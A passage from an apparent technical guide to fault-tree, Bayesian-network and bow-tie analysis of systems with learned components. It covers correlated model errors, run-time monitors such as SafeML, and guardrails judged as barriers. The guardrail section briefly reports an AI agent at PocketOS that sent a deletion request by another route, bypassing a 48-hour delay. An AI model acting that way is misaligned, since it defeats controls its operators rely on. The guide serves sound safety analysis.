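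Multiplying the detectors' failure rates also lets people claim a lower rate than they have tested. By the 3/n rule, a claim of 0.0001 for the pair needs 100 times as many trials as a claim of 0.01 for one detector. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires.

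### The beta factor

Hardware engineers usually allow for shared failures with the beta factor. It comes from Fleming and is still the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). The analyst splits each component's failures into those that happen independently and those that take out the whole group at once. β is the shared fraction. If each component fails with probability Q per demand, then for two components:

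P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.0011. A shared fraction of only 10 per cent makes the joint failure 11 times as likely as multiplying suggests. In the fault tree, the AND gate becomes:

- **Both detectors miss the pedestrian.** OR gate:
  - A shared cause makes both miss (0.001).
  - Each misses for its own reasons. AND gate (0.009 × 0.009).

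For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate β from the operating records of similar equipment. Two newly trained networks have no such records, so the 10 per cent is a guess. Like "the model learned it", "a shared cause" explains little until somebody names the cause. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) distinguishes the failure cause from the coupling factor, which is the condition that lets the cause reach several components. For the detectors, the failure cause might be a weakness on dark coats, and the coupling factor might be a public image set that both suppliers used for training.

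### Why separate development is not enough

Two suppliers who share nothing can still build detectors that miss the same people, because some people are harder to detect than others. Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical account of this in 1985, and Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, summarises the result. The derivation is short:

1. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the detectors that suppliers might have built that would fail on x. This is the difficulty of x.
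2. The suppliers work separately, so the chance that both their detectors fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x).
3. Averaged over the inputs that the car meets, the chance that both fail is E[θ²].
4. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure probability of a typical detector, so multiplying the failure probabilities of two such detectors gives (E[θ])². The probability that both fail on the same input is that product plus the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

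Suppose that a typical detector fails on 0.1 per cent of easy inputs, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and on 10 per cent of the rest:

- One detector fails: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109
- Both fail, by multiplying: 0.0109² ≈ 0.00012
- Both actually fail: 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010

Joint failure is about 8 times as likely as the independent estimate, and nearly all of it happens on the hard inputs.

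A β of about 8 per cent would give the same result for this pair, but not for three detectors. As *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* explains, common-cause models that share a β agree on every pair and differ in how failures spread through a larger group. For three detectors with the figures above:

| Assumption | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0000013 | 0.00035 |
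| Beta factor | 0.0009 | 0.0012 |
| Varying difficulty | 0.0001 | 0.0028 |

In a system that follows the majority of three networks, the beta factor assumes that a shared event always makes all three fail, but a hard input often makes only two fail. An analyst who uses the beta factor for such a system could therefore underestimate the failure probability by more than half.

### Programs written by people and by agents

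The classic test of independence used ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

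Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked them which parts had been hardest.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

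The ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, and its chance overlaps with the others account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 coincidences, compared with fewer than three expected. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 pairs these 21 form, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often despite being written by different agents or in different languages.

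Majority voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting the one bad program, which added 218 to the single-program mean. Without it, the average program failed 173 times. The median was zero for both single programs and groups, because 27 of the programs never failed.

The interceptor task may exaggerate how often separate programs fail together. Its specification joins many conditions with OR, so a wrong intermediate result often has no effect unless the other conditions are false. Errors in different programs therefore tend to cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop describes the task as something of a worst case in this respect.

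*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, still found strong dependence. It had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. About 66 per cent of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, rising to 72 per cent on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27 per cent when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

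### Correlated errors in trained models

The overlap can be even larger when the redundant parts are themselves trained models, rather than programs written by models as in those experiments. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested neural networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two networks that differed only in numerical precision misread 42 and 49 images. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of images misread by both would have been about 0.2, but the networks gave the same wrong answer on 21. That is half of the better network's errors, so a β of 10 per cent would have been far too low.

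A simpler network of a different design misread 160 images and gave the same wrong answer as the better network on 19 of them. Changing the design therefore removed hardly any of the shared errors.

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement arises because questions can have wrong options that are more tempting than others.

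Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave more similar wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found almost the opposite for programs, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. These results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs fail on the same test. Both measures matter to a voting system, which can catch two different wrong answers but will accept two identical ones. Similar errors are also a problem when one model grades another's answers, or when a guardrail is built on the same base model as the model it checks.

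In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote got 84.3 per cent right, which was worse than the best model alone, at 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The average model scored about 75 per cent, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so voting would be a reasonable choice for somebody who did not know which model was best. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which therefore does not support the researchers' inference that the group "knows" the answers.

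Adding more copies of one model achieves very little. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had agents based on a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation ρ between their errors was 0.70. The researchers converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

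N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4. Adding more agents can't raise it above 1/0.7, which is also about 1.4. The experiment's results fit the formula, since groups of 5 to 40 agents were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70 per cent. The correlation between different model families was lower, at 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have raised all these correlations.

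The effective number describes how much averaging helps, and a fault tree needs the probability that both models fail. If each fails with probability p, that is:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, a correlation of 0.08 makes joint failure 9 times as likely as it would be under independence, and a correlation of 0.40 makes it 41 times as likely. A correlation measured on hard quiz questions may not hold for rare failures, but even a weak correlation can make the probability calculated for an AND gate under independence far too low.

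### What the models share

An investigator who finds that two models failed together still has to find out why, because each cause has a different remedy.

| Shared cause | Sign of it after a failure | Change that would separate the models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both fail on inputs that the shared data lack or mislabel | Retrain one on separately collected data |
| Base model | The base model fails in the same way when tested alone | Build one on a different base model |
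| Architecture | A model of another design, trained on the same data, succeeds | Use that design for one of them |
| Specification | Both follow the same mistaken reading of the requirements | Correct the requirements |
| Hard inputs | Unrelated models fail too | Add a sensor or a person that finds these inputs easier |
| Evidence at run time | Both succeed when given correct information | Give each its own source |

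**Training data and architecture** are hard to separate, because models in use often share both. For the insurer Munich Re, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained common types of model on public datasets in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, though none was a product in use. When the models predicted house prices from the same data, every pair had positively correlated errors. This does not prove that the models share a fault, because a district with unusually high prices makes every model guess too low. In a test on images, two convolutional networks, a design often used for images, made errors that were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of other types of model trained on the same images. Sharing data was therefore not enough to make errors strongly correlated in this test.

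**A shared base model** can be difficult to discover, so different brand names are weak evidence that two models are independent. Li and colleagues found that products built on the same base model tend to be good or bad together across different tasks, but this does not show that they fail on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

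Later training can also make models more alike. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people or another model rated more highly. The correlation between errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

**A shared specification** affects even teams that have nothing else in common. Bishop describes three teams, in England, Norway and Finland, who wrote programs to protect a nuclear reactor. When researchers tested the programs against each other, all the faults they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some programs failed because the specification did not make clear which of two ways to measure an angle was correct. A more common fault in that experiment came from difficult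 geometry. The programs needed to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many computed the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that images on which every model failed did not seem inherently harder for people to classify. An attentive person may therefore catch errors that another model would repeat.

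Models that differ in every other respect can still fail together if they rely on the same **evidence at run time**. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as shutting down a copy of a database. If a change needs three approvals from five agents, and three of them read the same out-of-date status report, that one fault can produce all three approvals. The paper defines the smallest number of faults that could reach enough agents to approve a change, and proves that adding agents while still requiring three approvals never raises that number. Separate interfaces do not help if they query the same database. The paper relies on mathematical argument and simulations, and does not estimate how often such faults occur.

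### Checking the channels after a failure

After a collision with a pedestrian, the investigator should first test each redundant path through the system (called a channel) separately, replaying the exact recorded input it received at the time. If one detector finds the pedestrian in the replay, the detectors did not fail together, and the fault may be in the timing or in the software that combines their outputs.

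If both detectors miss the pedestrian, the investigator alters the image and runs each version through both. If brightening the image lets both find the pedestrian, that suggests they share a weakness in poor light. If brightening helps only one and removing the umbrella helps only the other, they probably failed for different reasons. With language models, the investigator can reword the question or replace a retrieved document instead.

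These variants help to explain one accident, but a joint failure rate requires fresh inputs from the same conditions of use. Nogueira and colleagues' method compares the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance:

Expected joint failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of inputs on which each channel fails, and T is the number of inputs. Suppose the investigator tests both detectors on 200 new images of pedestrians at dusk, then separates the people in dark coats:

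| Pedestrians | Number | First detector misses | Second detector misses | Both miss, expected | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 30 | 24 | 3.6 | 15 |
| In dark coats | 40 | 26 | 21 | 13.7 | 15 |
| Others | 160 | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |

Over all 200 images, the detectors miss together about four times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Within each group, the observed and expected numbers of joint misses are close. Dark coats therefore account for nearly all of the dependence, and the investigator can replace "a shared cause" in the fault tree with "the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat". If the overlap had stayed large within the groups, the investigator would have to keep looking for shared causes.

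The same comparison works for successive frames from one camera, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* treats as votes. With more than two channels, the investigator can measure how often two, three or more fail together and compare the results with the frequencies expected from their separate failure rates.

### When redundancy still pays

Redundancy works best when the channels find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the Eckhardt-Lee result to versions from different development processes, each with its own difficulties. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative:

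P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Suppose the car's second detector uses a thermal camera, which works poorly on hot afternoons, when the surroundings are about as warm as a person. Each detector still fails on 10 per cent of its hard inputs and 0.1 per cent of the others, but dusk and hot afternoons now account for different tenths of all inputs. The probability that both detectors fail drops to about 0.00002, a sixth of the independent estimate and about a fiftieth of the figure for two detectors that both work poorly at dusk. Using a different sensor can therefore reduce joint failures much more than using a different supplier.

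Redundancy also helps when the system can respond safely to disagreement between channels. A pair that stops on disagreement fails dangerously only if both channels are wrong, whereas a majority vote among three fails when any two are wrong. In the earlier example of varying difficulty, the probabilities of these failures are 0.0010 and 0.0028. However, the pair would stop on about 2 per cent of inputs. This may be acceptable for a machine tool, but a car that braked hard at every disagreement would cause other accidents.

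A vote helps protect against one unusually bad version. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, one version failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. If the developers know which model is best, though, they should test the vote against that model alone, since the Colombian benchmark shows that the vote can do worse.

Whatever the design, the joint failure probability used for the AND gate should come from testing the channels together. Until there are enough of those tests, the only safe figure is the failure probability of the better channel alone, which gives no credit for the extra model.

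## Bayesian networks, dynamic fault trees and component fault trees

An ordinary (static) fault tree can include a dark coat as one more basic event. But the tree can record only whether the coat was there and whether a miss followed, not that the coat made a miss more likely. Grimstad and Morozov (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, note that standard fault trees cannot model behaviour that changes over time or account for uncertainty, and list several extensions that engineers have developed. Four gaps matter most for a learned component:

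| What a static tree cannot express | Example | Extension that can |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of degradation | In rain, the detector finds pedestrians at 40 metres instead of 80 | Bayesian network |
| Dependence on conditions | Fog makes a miss 20 times as likely, but not certain | Bayesian network |
| The order of events | A safety monitor crashes before the detector misses somebody, not after | Dynamic fault tree |
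| Change after retraining | The new version is better at dusk and worse with cyclists | Component fault tree |

### From a fault tree to a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and conditions, called nodes, with arrows between them that never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

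P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

An analyst can mechanically convert a static fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each basic event becomes a node without parents and keeps its probability. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs, with a conditional probability table of zeros and ones. The network gives the same probability for the top event as the tree.

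The benefit comes from changing the tables afterwards. In the car's tree, an OR gate makes automatic braking fail if the detector misses the pedestrian or the actuator fails. Suppose the car also has a radar that stops it in 30 per cent of the detector's misses, and the analyst wants to allow for causes that the tree omits:

| Detector misses | Actuator fails | Chance that braking fails: OR gate | Chance that braking fails: revised |
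|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The analyst can also give a node more than two values, such as "early", "late" and "not at all" for pedestrian detection, or make one condition the parent of several failures.

### Reasoning backwards from a miss

A Bayesian network can also work out how likely each cause is once a failure has occurred. Suppose that 5 per cent of the car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and that the detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in fog and 1 per cent in clear air. In 10,000 encounters:

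- 500 happen in fog, and the detector misses 100 of those pedestrians.
- 9,500 happen in clear air, and it misses 95.

Of the 195 misses, 100 happened in fog, so the probability of fog given a miss is 100/195, or about 51 per cent, compared with a prior probability of 5 per cent.

If the driver also failed to brake, fog becomes even more likely. Suppose drivers fail to brake in 30 per cent of encounters in fog and 10 per cent in clear air, whether or not the detector works. The 10,000 encounters then include 30 double failures in fog and 9.5 in clear air, so the probability of fog given a double failure is 76 per cent. A static tree with independent events would multiply the overall failure rates of detector and driver, giving about 21 double failures instead of 39.5.

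The 51 per cent is the probability that there was fog, not that fog caused the miss. Even without fog, the detector would have missed about 5 of the 500 pedestrians. The 20 per cent might not be due to fog. If fog is most common at dawn, the low light could be the cause, and the calculation would give the same answer. To find out, investigators have to change one condition at a time, as in the earlier test with the umbrella.

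They can also usually look up whether there was fog, which makes the 51 per cent irrelevant. Backward reasoning is more useful for causes that left no record, such as a smear on the lens that has since been wiped off, and for deciding which of many possible causes to check first.

### Searching for triggering conditions nobody listed

The network described so far contains only conditions that somebody thought of. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, use a Bayesian network to look for triggering conditions missing from the list. They worked with recordings from test drives rather than accidents. A car with four lidars, which measure distance with laser light, drove mostly on European motorways, and a neural network detected the vehicles around it.

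The method has five steps:

1. Experts draw the network. Theirs had seven nodes. Weather affects the road surface and the light, these affect reflections, and reflections affect whether the system misses an object. So do occlusion (something is in the way) and truncation (part of the object is out of view).
2. A program fills in the tables by counting cases in 80 per cent of the data.
3. The program checks every object in the remaining 20 per cent for surprises. A miss is surprising if the network gave it a low probability, as it might for an object in plain view. An object counts as rare if its result is among the least probable 5 per cent by the standard of the first set.
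4. The program flags any scene in which more than 5 per cent of the objects are rare. Experts look at these scenes for a condition that the network lacks.
5. The researchers add the suspected condition and repeat the test. If fewer scenes are surprising, the condition may belong in the network.

On average, the program flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. In one set of 62 scenes flagged for surprising results about misses, the experts suggested a new condition in 33 and found nothing in 29. They then tested several changes:

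| Change to the network | Change in the number of flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Type of road (motorway or urban) affects misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects misses | +29.02% | Rejected |
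| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The verdict on road type is sensible, because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from urban roads. (Elsewhere the paper puts the whole dataset at around 20,000 instances.)

Traffic density is a useful lead, but the result does not establish it as a cause. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, unrecorded factor could explain the link. Experts also have to judge whether a drop is convincing, because there is no fixed rule. In eight cases they blamed errors in the reference labels, so the lidar system may have been right. They also suspected cars loaded on a trailer. An engineer could act on a condition that specific, but the experts could not test it because nobody had labelled the trailers.

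An investigator could enter the recorded conditions of an accident into a network like this one to estimate how likely a miss was. If those conditions made a miss likely, they are the natural place to start; otherwise, the investigator has a reason to look for new factors.

Finding these conditions remains difficult. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports on a project to detect obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with unreliability in unusual cases. To do so, it would first have needed a way to identify those cases.

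### When the order of failures matters

Suppose the car has a monitor that slows it when the camera images do not resemble the detector's training data. An accident requires the monitor to crash before the detector misses a pedestrian in an unfamiliar scene. If the miss comes first, the monitor has already slowed the car.

A dynamic fault tree can express this with a priority-AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a stated order. Suppose mechanics inspect the car every 100 hours. In that time the monitor crashes with probability 0.01, and the car meets an unfamiliar scene that defeats the detector with probability 0.1, each at a random moment. An ordinary AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A priority-AND gate that requires the crash to come before the scene gives about half that, 0.0005.

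Grimstad and Morozov describe two other dynamic gates. A functional dependency gate makes several parts fail when one trigger occurs. If the camera fails, for example, the detector and the monitor both lose their images. A spare gate brings in a backup when the main part fails. An idle pump may fail less often than a running one, so analysts reduce its failure rate by a dormancy factor. Such a factor makes little sense for a network's mistakes, which do not come from wear. A backup network that takes over in a difficult scene must also handle that scene immediately.

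To calculate probabilities for these gates, analysts often use a Markov chain, which lists every state the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The list grows quickly with the number of parts, and twenty parts that each either work or fail have more than a million combined states (2²⁰). Another option is a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same network for each time step.

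After an accident, investigators can check the order of events in the log. If the monitor's entries stop before the miss, the priority-AND gate fits. If the monitor was running and raised no alarm, it gave a wrong answer rather than crashing, and the tree needs a different event.

### Updating the tree while the system runs

The probabilities in a fault tree can also change during operation. A research group centred on the University of Hull has worked on this for both hardware and learned components, and *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation* (Aslansefat, 2023) combines the two lines of work.

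**SafeDrones** (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) deals with the hardware. It adds a layer of symptoms below a drone's fault tree, including battery level, motor status and processor temperature. Each basic event contains a small model that turns its symptom into a probability. For example, the processor has an expected life of 1,000 hours at 29°C, which falls to about 250 hours at 70°C using the paper's formula and values.

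The researchers simulated two faults using data from a drone inspecting power lines. The battery fell from 80 to 40 per cent after 250 seconds, and the processor began to overheat after 400 seconds. At 500 seconds the estimated probability of failure passed 0.9, the threshold for an emergency landing. That would be a late warning above a busy street, but the researchers leave the choice of threshold to safety experts. The probabilities are hard to interpret because the paper gives the mission's length as 750 seconds in one place and about 800 hours in another. The drone used a neural network to find electricity poles, but the fault tree in the test had no event for the network's mistakes. The researchers planned to add one using SafeML.

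**SafeML** (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) estimates how far new data have moved from the training data, a change known as distribution shift, without needing correct answers for the new data. It stores the distribution of each input feature during training, collects a batch of new inputs, and measures the distance between the stored and new distributions. One measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If 30 per cent of the training images but 80 per cent of the latest images fall below a certain brightness, the distance is at least 0.5. The system can carry on if the distance is small, but should ask a person to take over or use another method if it is large.

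The 2020 tests, which used artificial patterns and recordings of simulated network traffic that included attacks, show that such an estimate can be badly wrong. In one pattern no straight line can separate the two classes, so a classifier that draws straight lines was right only 59 per cent of the time on average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure estimated its accuracy at 77 per cent, and another measure estimated it at 98.6 per cent. The second measure gave 99.7 per cent for a classifier that was right 99.8 per cent of the time, so it barely distinguished the two classifiers. The traffic tests provide little evidence about real shift, because the researchers drew the training and test data at random from the same recordings.

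Engineers also have to decide how many inputs to collect and what distance is too large. SafeML's documentation gives no universally safe value for either. *Keep your Distance* (2022) addresses how to choose them, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists tuning the threshold as a challenge. Even a well-tuned alarm does not identify the cause of a shift, which engineers need to know to choose a remedy. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), Hindy, Luo and colleagues diagnose the cause by running several statistical tests on the incoming data at once, and report faster and more accurate results than earlier methods.

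An analyst could use such an estimate in the car's fault tree by giving the detector two miss probabilities, perhaps 0.01 for familiar images and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones. When the monitor reports a shift, the probability of a collision at the next encounter would rise from about 0.001 to 0.015. The 0.15 miss probability has to come from tests on unfamiliar images, because a distance between datasets is not a failure probability. The detector can also miss an ordinary pedestrian when there is no shift.

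Arshadizadeh and colleagues connect SafeML to a Bayesian network in a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader. A neural network reads speed limit signs, and SafeML compares each image with training images of the sign that the neural network predicted. The Bayesian network combines this comparison with speed, distance and sensor quality to give probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

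Without SafeML, "fully safe" could remain the most probable state, at 42 per cent, after the network misread a sign. When SafeML flagged the image, "critical ML failure" became the most probable state, at 42 or 54 per cent depending on speed, and the vehicle switched to a simpler driving mode. But two of the eight flagged cases were signs the network had read correctly. The researchers consider these false alarms harmless. Their tests concentrated on misread signs, so the results don't measure how often a platoon would slow down unnecessarily.

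### A separate tree for each module

Retraining creates a different problem, because an analyst with one large tree has to find every branch that the new model affects. A component fault tree avoids this by giving each module its own small tree. Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021), in *PANORover*, apply the method to a toy vehicle that detects objects with a neural network. Each module's tree has input failure modes (bad data arriving), output failure modes (bad data leaving), and gates and basic events between them. The analyst joins one module's output failure modes to the next module's input failure modes, following the connections between the modules. A component fault tree can express exactly what a classic fault tree can, but, as *ALFRED* (2021) points out, engineers can move a module and its safety model to a new setting together.

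When the module is a network, its inner tree needs something besides broken hardware. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, adds "deficiencies", each of which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition, and measures that counteract them. Siemens' US patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), gives an example of such a module. Adapted to the car's detector, it might look like this:

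- **Output failure mode: the detector reports no pedestrian when there is one.** OR gate:
  - The camera supplies a bad image (input failure mode).
  - A problem inside the module gets through. AND gate:
    - Something goes wrong. OR gate:
      - The processor fails (basic event).
      - The network meets a scene that it handles badly (deficiency).
    - The run-time check does not catch it (failed measure).

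After retraining, engineers replace this inner tree and leave the rest of the car's tree alone. The replacement needs its own test results, and the rest of the tree must already include the ways it can fail. If the new detector sometimes reports a pedestrian in the wrong place, the old tree has no output for that failure, so nothing downstream accounts for it. Even clearly separated modules can fail together if they share training data. Engineers should archive old inner trees because an investigator needs the one for the version that was running at the time of the accident.

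The patent describes assigning probabilities to deficiencies and calculating with them as usual, but Zeller's presentation states that no approach for quantifying deficiencies is available yet and suggests Bayesian networks as a possible solution. It also acknowledges that an insufficiency and its triggering condition sometimes belong in the tree as separate events. Separate events are the better choice for an investigator who needs to test the two separately.

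### Where the probabilities come from

Bayesian networks need many probabilities. A node with four yes-or-no parents has 16 rows in its conditional probability table, and one with ten has 1,024. If 200 test images were spread evenly over 16 rows, each row would have 12 or 13, too few to measure the rate of a rare failure. Adee and colleagues could calculate their probabilities from recorded data, but analysts often have to rely on experts' estimates.

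The output looks equally precise wherever the conditional probabilities come from. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report their results to four decimal places but do not give the source of the conditional probabilities behind them. In two cases that suggest a problem, the network read a limit of 60 km/h and SafeML flagged the image. The probability of "fully safe" was 0.0242 at a vehicle speed of 40 km/h and 0.0302 at 90 km/h, so according to the model, the vehicle was slightly more likely to be fully safe when driving well above the displayed limit.

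The fog example shows how much an uncertain input can matter. Suppose the 1 per cent miss rate in clear air comes from a large test, but the other two figures are an expert's estimates, and the expert thinks either could be off by a factor of about two:

| Share of encounters in fog | Miss rate in fog | Probability of fog after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% | 51% |
| 10% | 40% | 82% |

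A range of 17 to 82 per cent represents the uncertainty better than a single figure of 51 per cent, and its width is a reason to check the weather records before relying on the network. An analyst should mark which numbers come from measurements and which from judgement, then vary the judged ones across their plausible ranges. If the same suspected cause ranks first throughout, the network is a good guide to what to test first. If the order changes, measuring the number responsible for the change will help more than adding nodes.

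## Checking classifiers, guardrails and human reviewers as barriers

Several events in the trees so far are safeguard failures, such as a monitor crashing, a driver not braking, and a filter letting a false refund deadline through. Barrier analysis and bow-tie diagrams are ways to examine such safeguards directly. People usually call the safeguards around a language model guardrails, meaning filters, classifiers or rules that block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. Most guardrails fail the chemical industry's strict test for whether a safeguard counts as a barrier.

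### The process-safety test

Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, give three requirements for a barrier:

- **Effective:** it can completely stop the threat from causing the top event, without help from other barriers.
- **Independent:** it does not depend on the threat or on the other barriers against that threat.
- **Auditable:** somebody can check that it works.

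Slides by the companies DNV GL and CGE define independence as having no failure modes in common with other barriers, and accept a barrier after the top event even if it only makes the consequences less severe. DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance for Australian military aviation, illustrates dependence on the threat with a system that needs engine power and so cannot protect an aircraft against engine failure.

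An active barrier must also detect the problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency shutdown valve can only act, so the barrier consists of the valve, a pressure sensor and the controller that connects them.

Johnson and colleagues set strict rules for what counts as a barrier because long lists of safeguards give people false confidence. One drilling contractor's bow-tie diagram had 20 supposed barriers before the top event and 32 after it. Under the strict rules, each threat usually has between one and five. The rules exclude training, audits and maintenance from the diagram's main line because these keep barriers working but cannot stop an accident themselves.

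### Five common safeguards

| Safeguard | Effective? | Independent? | Auditable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input filter**, which blocks unwanted requests | No. It misses some, and the model can also fail on a harmless request | Only if it shares no weaknesses with the model | Yes, with labelled requests | Reduces the failure rate |
| **Output classifier**, which scores replies and blocks bad ones | No. It misses some even in perfect condition | Only if it shares no weaknesses with the model | Yes, with labelled replies | Reduces the failure rate |
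| **Out-of-distribution detector**, which flags inputs unlike the training data | No. It only detects, and models also fail on familiar inputs | Often not, because it uses the same camera or processor | Partly, for the unfamiliar inputs that testers think of | Reduces the failure rate, if something acts on the alarm |
| **Human reviewer** | No. People overlook errors | Doubtful, if the reviewer sees the model's answer first | Yes, with planted errors | Reduces the failure rate |
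| **Hard permission limit**, software outside the model that refuses a type of action | Yes, for that action | Yes, if the model cannot change it | Yes, by attempting the action | Passes |

A permission limit is an effective barrier only if it covers every route to the action. At PocketOS, the hosting company's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its request another way. A rule in the system prompt works only if the model follows it, so it is not a hard limit. It can't be relied on when the model makes a mistake, just as DASA's engine-powered system can't be relied on when the engine fails.

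Permission limits also apply only to actions. They can't stop a chatbot from writing a false sentence, so a company that lets one talk to customers has to rely largely on safeguards that fail the test.

### A bow-tie for a shop's chatbot

Take the shop whose chatbot sometimes gives a refund deadline of 90 days instead of 30. The top event is that the chatbot displays a deadline that differs from the shop's policy. The bow-tie might look like this:

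| Side | Threat or consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The policy is missing from the prompt | Input filter, detector for unfamiliar questions, output classifier with staff review |
| Left | The shop's policy file, which supplies the prompt, is out of date | Input filter, detector for unfamiliar questions |
| Left | The model ignores the policy and gives a deadline common in other shops | Input filter, detector for unfamiliar questions, output classifier with staff review |
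| Right | The customer returns the item too late and loses money | Email stating the real deadline, managers who honour the displayed one |
| Right | The chatbot issues a refund that the shop does not owe | Payment system that refuses late refunds |

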